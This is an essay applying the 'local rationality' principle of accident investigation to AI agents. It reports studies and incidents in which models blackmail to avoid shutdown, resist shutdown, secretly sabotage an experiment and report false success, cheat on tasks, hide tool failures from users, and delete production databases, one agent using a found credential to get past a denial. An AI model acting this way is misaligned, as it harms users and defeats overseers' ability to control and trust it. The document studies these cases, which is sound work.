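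The controller detected flow by sensing separate drops. A blocked tube and an uncontrolled stream both produced no separate drops, so the controller gave the same alarm for opposite conditions. The flow was also hard to see because the sensor covered the chamber where the drops fell, an aluminium shield hid the level in the bag, and with five controllers it was hard to tell which tube went where. When the team searched for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the nitroprusside controller was off and took this to mean that no drug was flowing. They turned their attention to the bags only when somebody went to hang another drug on the same stand.

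In the last step, investigators describe the same events in general terms, tying each term to evidence in the record, so that they can compare the case with others. The device's misleading feedback gave the physicians a false belief about its state, and they did not revise that belief while the patient needed all their attention. They also switched from looking for the cause to treating the effect. Woods and colleagues contrast this with a simulator study in which about a third of physicians undertreated low blood pressure while concentrating on finding its source. The team in the operating room did not know about the overdose, but the drugs they chose were ideal for counteracting it.

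This is good evidence that the team's conduct was reasonable and not merely understandable. They suspected the right cause, checked it and ruled it out because of a misleading display, and they treated the patient better than many of their peers did. A strict reviewer could still ask why nobody wondered how the blood pressure could be falling while the alarm suggested that no drug was flowing. The reconstruction cannot show whether another team would have noticed this.

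Dekker admits that any such account remains a "fictional story", and asks investigators to leave a trail from data to conclusion that others can check. The trail guards against some mistakes, but several stories may fit the same data. His example of a bad reconstruction is the official report on an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators attributed the crew's errors to their hurry to land, and assembled the evidence for hurry from fragments spread over more than half an hour, each with its own context. An investigator who expects an action to have made sense can pick out fragments in the same way.

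Read and colleagues object more broadly to analysing individuals. An accident can result from many people's normal work, so they want investigators to analyse the whole system. Investigators can meet this objection by applying local rationality to more than one person. The Dryden inquiry, for example, examined the situations of the captain, the airline, its parent company and a regulator that had lost staff and money.

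### A finding, a working rule or a tautology?

Dekker calls local rationality an empirical regularity found in research since the 1940s. He then adds that what people do has to make sense to them, because otherwise they would not do it. An empirical finding could have turned out otherwise, but this second claim rules out any counterexample in advance. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend, then by this reasoning overtaking made sense to him, whatever else we learn about him.

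It is not literally true that everything people do makes sense to them at the time. The B-17 pilots who retracted their landing gear meant to move the flaps, and only the action they intended made sense to them. Local rationality is therefore a principle about how people form intentions, and it does not explain slips in carrying them out.

The local rationality principle can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, what a person believed, noticed and wanted explains every deliberate action they took. On the strong reading, their beliefs, attention and goals were also reasonable, so a competent person with the same information and under the same pressures could well have done the same.

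Supporters of the principle switch between these readings. Woods and Cook write that rationality here does not mean agreement with external standards such as policies or procedures, which suggests the weak reading. Woods and colleagues write that people are "doing reasonable things" given their knowledge, objectives and limited resources, which sounds like the strong one. The new view as a whole is just as loosely defined. Le Coze considers Dekker's argument more radical than those of the researchers Dekker drew on, and Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises several programmes that share the new-view label, including Safety-II, which studies how work normally succeeds. Supporters can fairly reply that a vague label does not make every idea under it vague, but that defends local rationality only if they say which reading they mean.

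The weak reading is close to a tautology, but it is a good working rule, and Woods and colleagues call local rationality an assumption. An investigator who assumes that an action made sense to the person who took it will look for that person's reasons, and can then test the explanation. In the hypotension case, the explanation is that the physicians trusted the word "off" and could not see the bag. That explanation can be tested by checking whether other teams make the same mistake with the same controller, and whether a visible bag or a better flow sensor helps them avoid it.

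Woods and colleagues report a test of this kind from nuclear power. When a tube breaks in a steam generator, radioactive water leaks into a part of the plant where radiation is normally absent, and monitors there give operators a nearly unmistakable sign. The researchers predicted that if a power failure disabled those monitors, diagnosis would take much longer, because operators would have to rely on an unusually high water level in one generator, which takes longer to appear. Experienced crews showed this delay in both simulators and real accidents, as did a computer model of their reasoning.

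The strong reading is an ordinary claim about a particular person, and it can be false. In a flight-simulation study by Ute Fischer and colleagues, which Woods and Cook describe, crews had to handle several problems at once. The better crews saw how the problems affected one another and prepared for what would come next, while the weaker ones traded one problem for another. Written procedures existed for every problem. All the crews faced the same scenario, so it alone cannot explain the difference. The weaker crews surely had a different view from the inside, as a defender of local rationality can say, but this supports only the weak reading.

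Colleagues can also reject the strong reading. Senior anaesthetists reviewed the treatment of the heart-failure patient and told the anaesthetist, whom they worked with every day, that there was "no logic whatsoever" in it. They were commenting after the event, so hindsight bias may explain some of their severity. But they also gave a reason that does not depend on the outcome, which was that a patient with very high blood sugar who receives extra diuretic risks losing too much fluid. They could not understand why this risk had been overlooked.

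### Broken rules, recklessness and motivated reasoning

Local rationality can explain even deliberate rule-breaking. Woods and colleagues describe an anaesthetist in charge of a hospital's emergency operations one weekend. The general rule was to keep an anaesthetist free for accident victims, who might need surgery at less than ten minutes' notice. She broke this rule by assigning everyone available, including herself, to operations that were already waiting. The waiting cases were becoming more urgent, nobody had warned of an accident victim on the way, and finishing early would free her staff by late evening, when accident victims were more likely to arrive. No accident victims arrived during the operations.

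We can ask whether her decision was reasonable without relying on the outcome. Accident victims who needed immediate surgery came once or twice a week, and all the operations would be under way at once for about an hour. If arrivals were equally likely at any hour of the week, the chance of one in that hour was roughly 1 per cent, and it was probably lower so early in the day. Delay, however, was certain to affect patients who already needed surgery. This comparison favours her decision, though it would do so less if an accident victim would almost certainly have died without an anaesthetist and the other patients could safely have waited another hour.

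Read and colleagues argue that rules make trade-offs between safety and efficiency harder to see. A manager who cannot afford more staff appears to be balancing competing demands. A frontline worker may be making the same kind of trade-off, but because there is a rulebook, the worker appears only to be obeying or disobeying it.

Recklessness is harder to accommodate. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, for a reason that does not justify it. Dekker writes that people do not come to work to do a bad job, and Read and colleagues say that people, by definition, never intend an accident, but neither claim rules out recklessness, because a reckless person does not intend an accident either. The weak reading covers a drunk driver who wants to get home, since he has a view from the inside, but the strong reading does not, because his view was unreasonable.

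Another difficulty is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them and discount the evidence against it. A captain who is anxious to depart may persuade himself that the ice on the wing is thin, and given that belief, taking off makes sense. An investigator who takes such beliefs as given will always find that the action made sense, so the investigator also has to ask how the person came to hold the belief.

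The answer may be hard to find, because people who are honestly fixated on a wrong assessment also explain away contrary evidence. Woods and Cook warn that reviewers who are baffled by an action tend to blame motivation, such as not trying hard enough. It helps to check whether the person made easy checks that might have given an unwelcome answer. The hypotension team, for instance, looked at the controller they had been operating themselves.

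### Does explaining an action excuse it?

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two physicians prominent in patient safety, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals needed to balance "no blame" with accountability. They accepted "no blame" for most errors, which competent people make while trying to do their jobs well, but not for clinicians who repeatedly ignore a well-supported safety rule, such as cleaning hands between patients. For clinicians who continued after a warning, they proposed penalties such as a short suspension from patient care.

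Supporters of the new view can reply that such a common failure probably has common causes, such as badly placed sinks or too little time between patients. They can add that punishment encourages people to hide what they do, as the nuclear workers hid their adaptations. Wachter and Pronovost anticipated part of this reply, and wanted penalties only after a hospital had trained its staff, made the rule as easy as possible to follow and set up fair monitoring. A clinician who still does not clean their hands under those conditions will have a view from the inside, perhaps that their hands looked clean and they were in a hurry, but that view will be much harder to call reasonable.

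The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. The weak reading of local rationality excuses nobody, because it applies equally to careful and reckless people. The strong reading does tend to excuse people, since it is usually unfair to blame someone for doing what a competent colleague would have done. But an investigator who wants to excuse someone on these grounds has to show that the action was reasonable, and cannot do so just by citing the principle. Better evidence would come from putting other competent people in the same situation, without telling them how it ended, and seeing what they do.

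## Does the reasoning carry over from people to AI agents?

Woods and colleagues derived local rationality from the limits of any finite problem-solver, so the principle should apply to an AI agent as well as a pilot. But supporters of the new view also make assumptions about workers' good faith and how blame affects workers. Those assumptions come from experience with people, and most of them don't hold for a trained model.

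### What an agent has to go on

At each step, a language model works from its context, the text that the scaffold passes to it. The context usually includes a system prompt describing the agent's role and rules, the user's requests, and the output of tools the agent has used. If any of this is wrong or missing, the agent may have no other way of finding out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

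A context also has a maximum length. When a long task approaches that limit, the scaffold usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove the user's instructions.

This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives agents broad permissions on a user's accounts. According to Fortune (2026), she told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She had also tried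 to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but was not sure she had found them all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They told an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue, without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's rule.

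The lost rule does not fully explain the deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule. Even when the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summaries may have misled the agent in other ways, since at least one described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

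Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules may exist only in the conversation, so compaction can leave it still good at its task but without its instructions about what not to do.

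It is unclear whether to attribute this failure to the scaffold or the model. The scaffold controls when compaction happens and the instructions for the summary, but the agent's own model usually writes it, so the loss also reflects that model's judgment about what matters. Even so, a design change alone can be the remedy. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17 per cent of such rules on average. Adding a component that extracts the rules and attaches them to the summary raised this to over 90 per cent without changing the model.

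Training also affects how an agent interprets its context. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, describes a maths test given to DeepSeek R1 with documentation saying that scoring too well would affect its deployment. R1 often took this as an instruction to do badly. The essay suggests that models may learn to treat surprising details as hints because such details usually matter in training tasks. A customer can read and edit a prompt, but can't see a habit like this until something triggers it.

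AI agents have counterparts to all three influences that Woods and Cook identified in people: knowledge, attention and goals. An agent's knowledge comes from its context and its training, and like a person's, it can be inert, meaning that the agent has it but doesn't use it when it applies. Ezell and colleagues mention models that refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the user encodes it in base-64, a way of writing data as a string of characters.

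An agent's attention can fail even when the relevant information is in its context. Salle and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context. A reminder can help. In one of the essay's cases, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write a prompt that would improve an older model's general ability at maths. Kimi often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt instead. It stopped when the scaffold made it record, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing this.

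Agents also receive conflicting goals, for instance when a user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, but this does not help when the conflicting instructions come from the same person.

### When the situation explains alarming behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail an executive in a simulation to avoid being shut down. The model acted as an agent that read a fictional company's emails and learned that the executive was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs.

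*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on a prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The essay also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. The 86 per cent rate was therefore largely the effect of one sentence in the prompt, which makes it a poor measure of the model's desire to survive.

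But the sentence did not tell the model to blackmail anyone. If a manager asked an employee to think about his future at the company and the employee responded with blackmail, few people would blame the manager's wording. Other models also behaved differently in much the same situation. Google DeepMind ran a version of the test without that instruction, and its own Gemini model still sent a blackmail email in at least one run, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically.

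Unclear priorities seem to explain a second alarming result. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request the problems one at a time, and after its third request a message warned that requesting another would shut it down. It immediately requested the next problem in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. That figure rose to 84 per cent when the prompt told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, and to 100 per cent when the prompt made clear that this instruction took priority over all others. It stayed at 100 per cent even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini.

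The 7 per cent exaggerates the original problem, because the researchers counted any other response as resistance, including an attempt to save the answers. The improvement is still good evidence that the model was unsure which instruction took priority. But Gemini could also have resisted because being shut down would stop it finishing its task, and given way only to an explicit order. That would be more worrying, because many other things could stop an agent finishing a task, and nobody can write an order in advance for each of them.

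Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a different kind of explanation in tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, using hints that are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The prompt includes an instruction not to cheat, but the model often does, for example by opening the file that contains the number. The team had another model read Gemini's reasoning in this and two other sets of tests and classify how Gemini interpreted the situation. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation.

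Seeing the task as a puzzle partly explains why Gemini's actions made sense to it, since people may do things in a game or a play that would be wrong elsewhere. However, the team had no direct evidence that seeing a puzzle caused the bad behaviour. They also didn't think it excused the model, since real work can feel like a puzzle too. Even in a puzzle, the request not to cheat also applied.

In each of these cases the situation affected what happened, as the runway lights did in the 747 crash, but so did the model. Hindsight affects these explanations too, because instructions look more ambiguous once a researcher has found the wording that stops the behaviour.

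### Why good faith cannot be presumed

Dekker says that people do not come to work to do a bad job. That is reasonable to presume of pilots, who may die in their own crashes, and of nurses, who trained for years to look after patients. There is no comparable evidence for presuming it of a model. A model's tendencies come from whatever its training rewarded, which may not be what the developer wanted. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

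Some models also act against instructions they have clearly understood. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research project that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Records in the simulation showed that Gemini had objected and that the project leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly overwrote a required file with zeros, so that the experiment would appear to work but remove nothing, and then reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly whether anyone had made local changes.

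Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. All eleven other models sometimes interfered openly, but only one interfered secretly, in a single run. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced such failures, so these rates are little evidence of how often models interfere in ordinary use. They also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour. But even a few clear cases show that an investigator cannot assume that a model acted in good faith.

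*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a more mundane case, based on an official tutorial from Google and Kaggle, a data science platform. The system prompt requires a currency-conversion agent to use a calculation tool and forbids it to do any arithmetic itself. When the tool returned no number, Gemini 3 Pro calculated the final amount itself in 16 of 20 runs. It never told the user that anything had gone wrong. In some runs, it acknowledged the rule in its chain of thought and considered admitting that the tool had failed.

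The agent had instructions to stop if a tool reported an error, but this tool had reported success without giving a result. A defender of the model could therefore blame the instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Singh's study of a similar case, in which clear instructions about what to do when the tool failed eliminated the violations. The gap in the instructions may explain why Gemini did the sum, but it does not explain why Gemini didn't tell the user what had happened, since nothing in the prompt prevented that.

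An investigator has to find out whether the agent acted in good faith, because presuming bad faith would be no better than presuming good faith. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours, including the blackmail and shutdown results, for which researchers later found more benign explanations.

### Blame, reporting and identical copies

The new view objects that blame is unfair to workers and discourages them from reporting mistakes. These objections are much weaker when applied to a model. No one loses their livelihood when a model is retrained. Philosophers disagree about whether a model could have interests of its own, but the usual argument about fairness at work does not depend on that question and cannot settle it.

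Investigators also don't need an agent to volunteer a report if someone has kept its prompts, tool calls and reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store these records and share them with investigators when necessary. They note that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements that developers would store nothing.

Punishment may still teach a model to conceal things, although the mechanism is different. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that if developers train a model on a monitor's findings, it may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating had this effect. People who work with agents can also be afraid to report failures. We know what Yue thinks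 went wrong with her inbox because she was willing to describe it despite the embarrassment.

Another difference is that a model runs in many copies with the same dispositions. Nurses have different habits, so if several competent nurses make the same mistake, the cause is probably something about the ward. But if the same model breaks a rule in 16 of 20 runs, the cause may be a bad habit that every copy shares, even if only some situations bring it out. To find out whether the situation would mislead a competent agent, an investigator would have to put other models, or people, in it.

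An agent's judgment is also part of its design, because the developer chose the training data and feedback that shaped it and can change them. A model therefore resembles the B-17's levers as well as its pilots, and the new view gives no reason to exempt it from redesign. Chapanis could change a lever's shape directly, but a developer can influence a model's judgment only through training and, as with GPT-4o's flattery, may not know which change produced which habit.

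### Mistake, misalignment and the two readings

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish mistakes from misalignment. An AI system makes a mistake when it causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions.

Whether a model was confused or acted deliberately affects what a company should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical case in which a model deletes code that monitors its actions. Blocking destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will look for a way around the block.

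On the strong reading of local rationality, an action was reasonable; on the weak reading, the agent merely had reasons for it. These readings do not correspond to mistakes and misalignment respectively, because a mistake can be reasonable or careless. For example, an agent may reasonably delete spam if its summary wrongly describes that as its task. But an agent that guesses which of two databases is the test copy, when it could easily check, has been careless.

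Misalignment is usually unreasonable, but there may be exceptions. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 works for a founder who is misleading his investors about how much money is left. In one run it first helps him, then finds stronger evidence and warns the investors, even though he has told it to stop taking actions. It knowingly disobeys him, but many people would defend an employee who did the same.

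The weak reading covers all of these cases, including Gemini's sabotage, which made sense given its objection to the experiment. So showing that an action made sense to the agent does not show that it was a mistake.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it includes an instinct-like bias acquired in training, or a trained belief that a harmful action is good. Gemini's tendency to see puzzles might count as misalignment in this sense, even if Gemini was sincere. The essay uses their terms but reserves "misalignment" for cases in which the system knew it was violating the user's intent when it acted. This is closer to the ordinary distinction between an honest error and a deliberate one.

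### Does a model have beliefs and motives at all?

Some researchers doubt that we should describe models in these terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who lived with the apes were convinced that the animals were using language. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim may have learned only that making plenty of signs brought food. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models may scheme, but they want proper control conditions, less reliance on anecdotes and no unwarranted talk of mental states.

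A model may also lack a single set of beliefs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another represents it as wrong. The chain of thought cannot settle what a model believed, because it may leave out what influenced the model. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which hints often changed models' answers, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

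These doubts apply to reassuring explanations as well as alarming ones. "Gemini thought it was solving a puzzle" attributes a belief to the model just as "Gemini wanted to survive" attributes a desire.

The best defence of this language is that it can be useful without implying that a model has a mind like ours. The essay adopts something like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps predict what it will do. On this approach, a motive is a simple factor that explains a model's behaviour across many situations. Similarly, when Ezell and colleagues say that an agent overlooked or misunderstood something, they mean that its behaviour had an observable flaw, without assuming a human-like mental state behind it.

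Local rationality needs no more than this, because investigators can test such descriptions by checking what they predict. If an agent deleted emails because it "believed" it had permission, reminding it of the rule should reduce the deletions, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment it did. If Gemini resisted shutdown because it "wanted" to survive, threatening to replace it should have made it resist more, but with clear instructions it complied every time.

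## What lay behind the cases in which coding agents deleted production systems?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three coding agents deleted, or reportedly deleted, live systems. One worked in Replit, a service for building software by describing it in plain language. Another was Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The third worked in Cursor, a coding assistant that a small company called PocketOS was using. The second stories of these cases rest mostly on statements by the companies involved, and those companies disagree on some points and had customers to reassure.

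Programmers normally separate the production system, which customers use, from development and staging systems, where they can test changes safely. At Replit and PocketOS, an agent that was supposed to be working in development or staging damaged production.

### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was on his ninth day of building an app with Replit's agent when he found that it had deleted his production database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune reported that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure", and quoted Lemkin asking how anyone could use Replit in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

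This first story describes the agent's orders accurately. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had standing instructions in a file to make no changes without permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr reports another eleven warnings in capital letters.

In the second story, the agent could delete live data during development work because Replit then used a single database for previews, testing and the live app. SaaStr's team had never imagined that development and the live app shared a database, and wondered afterwards whether that was its own fault. The freeze existed only as text, and nothing made the agent wait for approval. SaaStr concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze within Replit's architecture. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and said that this should "never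 be possible".

The agent told Lemkin that Replit could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried a rollback and recovered the data. SaaStr blames the wrong answer on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the answer himself.

It is less clear how the data disappeared. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent telling Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since he last logged in. The agent then wrote that it had panicked on seeing this and run "db:push", a command that usually updates a database's structure to match the code. If that order is right, the data may already have been gone when the agent ran the command. An earlier command could have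 deleted it, or the agent could have misread a failed query and then deleted data that was still there. Choosing between these explanations would require Lemkin's exact prompts and the full sequence, which, as The Stack notes, he did not publish.

An experiment supports the claim that the shared database mattered. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident as a software project under a code freeze and asked agents to fix a bug in it. In one version, running the project's tests wiped the records in the production database. The other version differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Agents running on current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it.

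The rebuild shows that a routine action can delete production records when the database is shared. Lemkin may have lost his data another way, because his agent reported running a different command. The agents left the records intact in about half of the sessions with the shared database, so the outcome also depended on what the agent did.

### "User error, not AI error" at Amazon

In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer in one of two regions in mainland China. Cost Explorer shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times published *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that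 the cause was "user error, not AI error".

The headline and the reply are competing first stories, one blaming a machine and the other a person. Amazon has a commercial interest in the story that blames a person, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

The details Amazon gave do not fit its label of user error very well. Its public statement specified that the error was "misconfigured access controls", and it told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". But the engineer may not have set those permissions or known about them. Somebody configured the role that granted them, and whatever checks AWS had on such roles did not catch the problem. The word "user" draws attention to the engineer, but the rest of the explanation is about how AWS controls access to its own systems.

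Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, so Kiro could do whatever the engineer could. They also said that the engineers made the changes without the usual approval from a second person. It seems more likely that AWS's systems let the engineers proceed without approval than that they skipped a required one, because Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident. Skipping a required approval would be some support for "user error".

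CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro itself asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon has not explained whether the engineer switched this off or approved the deletion without understanding what it would do. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has not confirmed that there was a deletion. Amazon also has not described any backups or said how it restored the service, and AWS wrote a postmortem only for internal use.

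The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking this closely. Such a target is a typical blunt-end pressure, and there are signs that staff felt it. Employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called KiroRank, which Amazon closed in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Amazon told Fortune that it discourages using such figures to measure productivity. But nobody has shown that the target influenced the engineers in December, and a developer could meet it without using an agent on a production system.

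A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one involving another AI tool "entirely foreseeable". Fischhoff's students made the same kind of judgment about the Gurkhas, and the employee's judgment would be more convincing if somebody had written it down before December.

Amazon's best argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Amazon is right about the permissions, since a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but the argument doesn't address how likely a person would have been to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

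"User error" therefore stops the inquiry at a person, much as "pilot error" did in 1947. Here, though, the agent was closer to the deletion than the engineer was, so Amazon had to look past the agent to find a person to blame. The label discourages people from asking why Kiro would choose to delete a live environment, and from asking about permissions and approval. Amazon's explanation of a later incident went further. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This still blames a user, but it also gives an investigator a reason to examine the systems.

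### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor working on a routine task in staging, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

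The OECD's incident database has only the first story. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and mentions neither the token nor the recovery of the data. Crane rejected this kind of account from the start. He blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not work, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and its practice of deleting volumes without confirmation. He gave less attention to his own company's part. PocketOS had left the token in a file that the agent could read, and its newest recoverable backup was three months old.

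Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees with Crane's on the command and on most of what made it possible, but differs on tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one had the broadest scope available, but conceded that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent data might be lost for good. Railway had separate disaster backups off-site and recovered everything, but Crane was still waiting for an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports a Railway spokesperson's explanation that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working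 on the case.

We have enough detail to ask, for each condition, whether changing it alone would have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Condition | Possible change | Would this change alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent checks what the volume holds, or asks Crane | Yes, it would have prevented the loss |
| The token allowed every operation | A token that can only manage web domains, which was its purpose | Yes, Railway would have refused the command |
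| Railway asked for no confirmation | A person must approve the deletion through a separate channel, such as email | Probably, if that person read the request carefully |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay before the deletion becomes final | It would not have stopped the command, but PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| The backups were on the same volume | Backups on separate storage, beyond the token's reach | It would not have prevented the outage, but PocketOS would have lost only the data added since the last backup |

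The agent's guess and each of the design choices were causes of the loss, because every condition in the table made a difference. But some of the changes are less reliable than they look. PocketOS created the token to manage domains for its services, so even a narrower one might have needed access to production. Abdelwahab says Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects or environments a program can reach, but he mentions no limits on what it can do there, apart from a separate system for outside apps. A token for PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have allowed the deletion. A confirmation step could also fail if the agent could complete it, which is why Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot give.

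The missing delay is the hardest design choice to defend. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab had described how the delay worked in a technical post before the incident. Only the older interface that the agent used lacked it, because customers' automated scripts relied on Railway to carry out any authenticated command immediately. That made sense when people wrote the scripts for a known purpose, but less so once Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents.

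The data was recovered from off-site backups, but not in time for the Saturday after the deletion, when customers arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories and emails.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested some of these remedies. When they ran scripted mistakes on four database systems, the vendors' minimum recommended backups undid every loss of protected data. Restricted permissions were less reliable. In tests with small AI models on eight systems, they eliminated the loss of original records on two systems but left it almost unchanged on four, partly because the restricted accounts could still delete individual records. The researchers also planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents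 used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. Qwen3.5-9B saw the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20.

These models are far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates are weak evidence about Cursor's agent. But the behaviour resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle and looked for a credential to get past it. A company that narrows an agent's own permissions also has to keep broader credentials where the agent cannot find them.

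A catalogue that gives each incident one root cause can keep only one row of such a table. When a report names several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision, and they would label the deletion of the wrong database "wrong target". This fixed rule makes it possible to compare hundreds of incidents, but it is also a stop rule, which determines where the search for causes ends. It will tend to select the agent's guess and leave out the token and the backups.

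### What the agents wrote when questioned

Both Lemkin and Crane asked their agents to explain themselves, and their replies became the most widely quoted part of each story. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so his question already contained the accusation. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent agreed, listed the instructions it had broken and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score.

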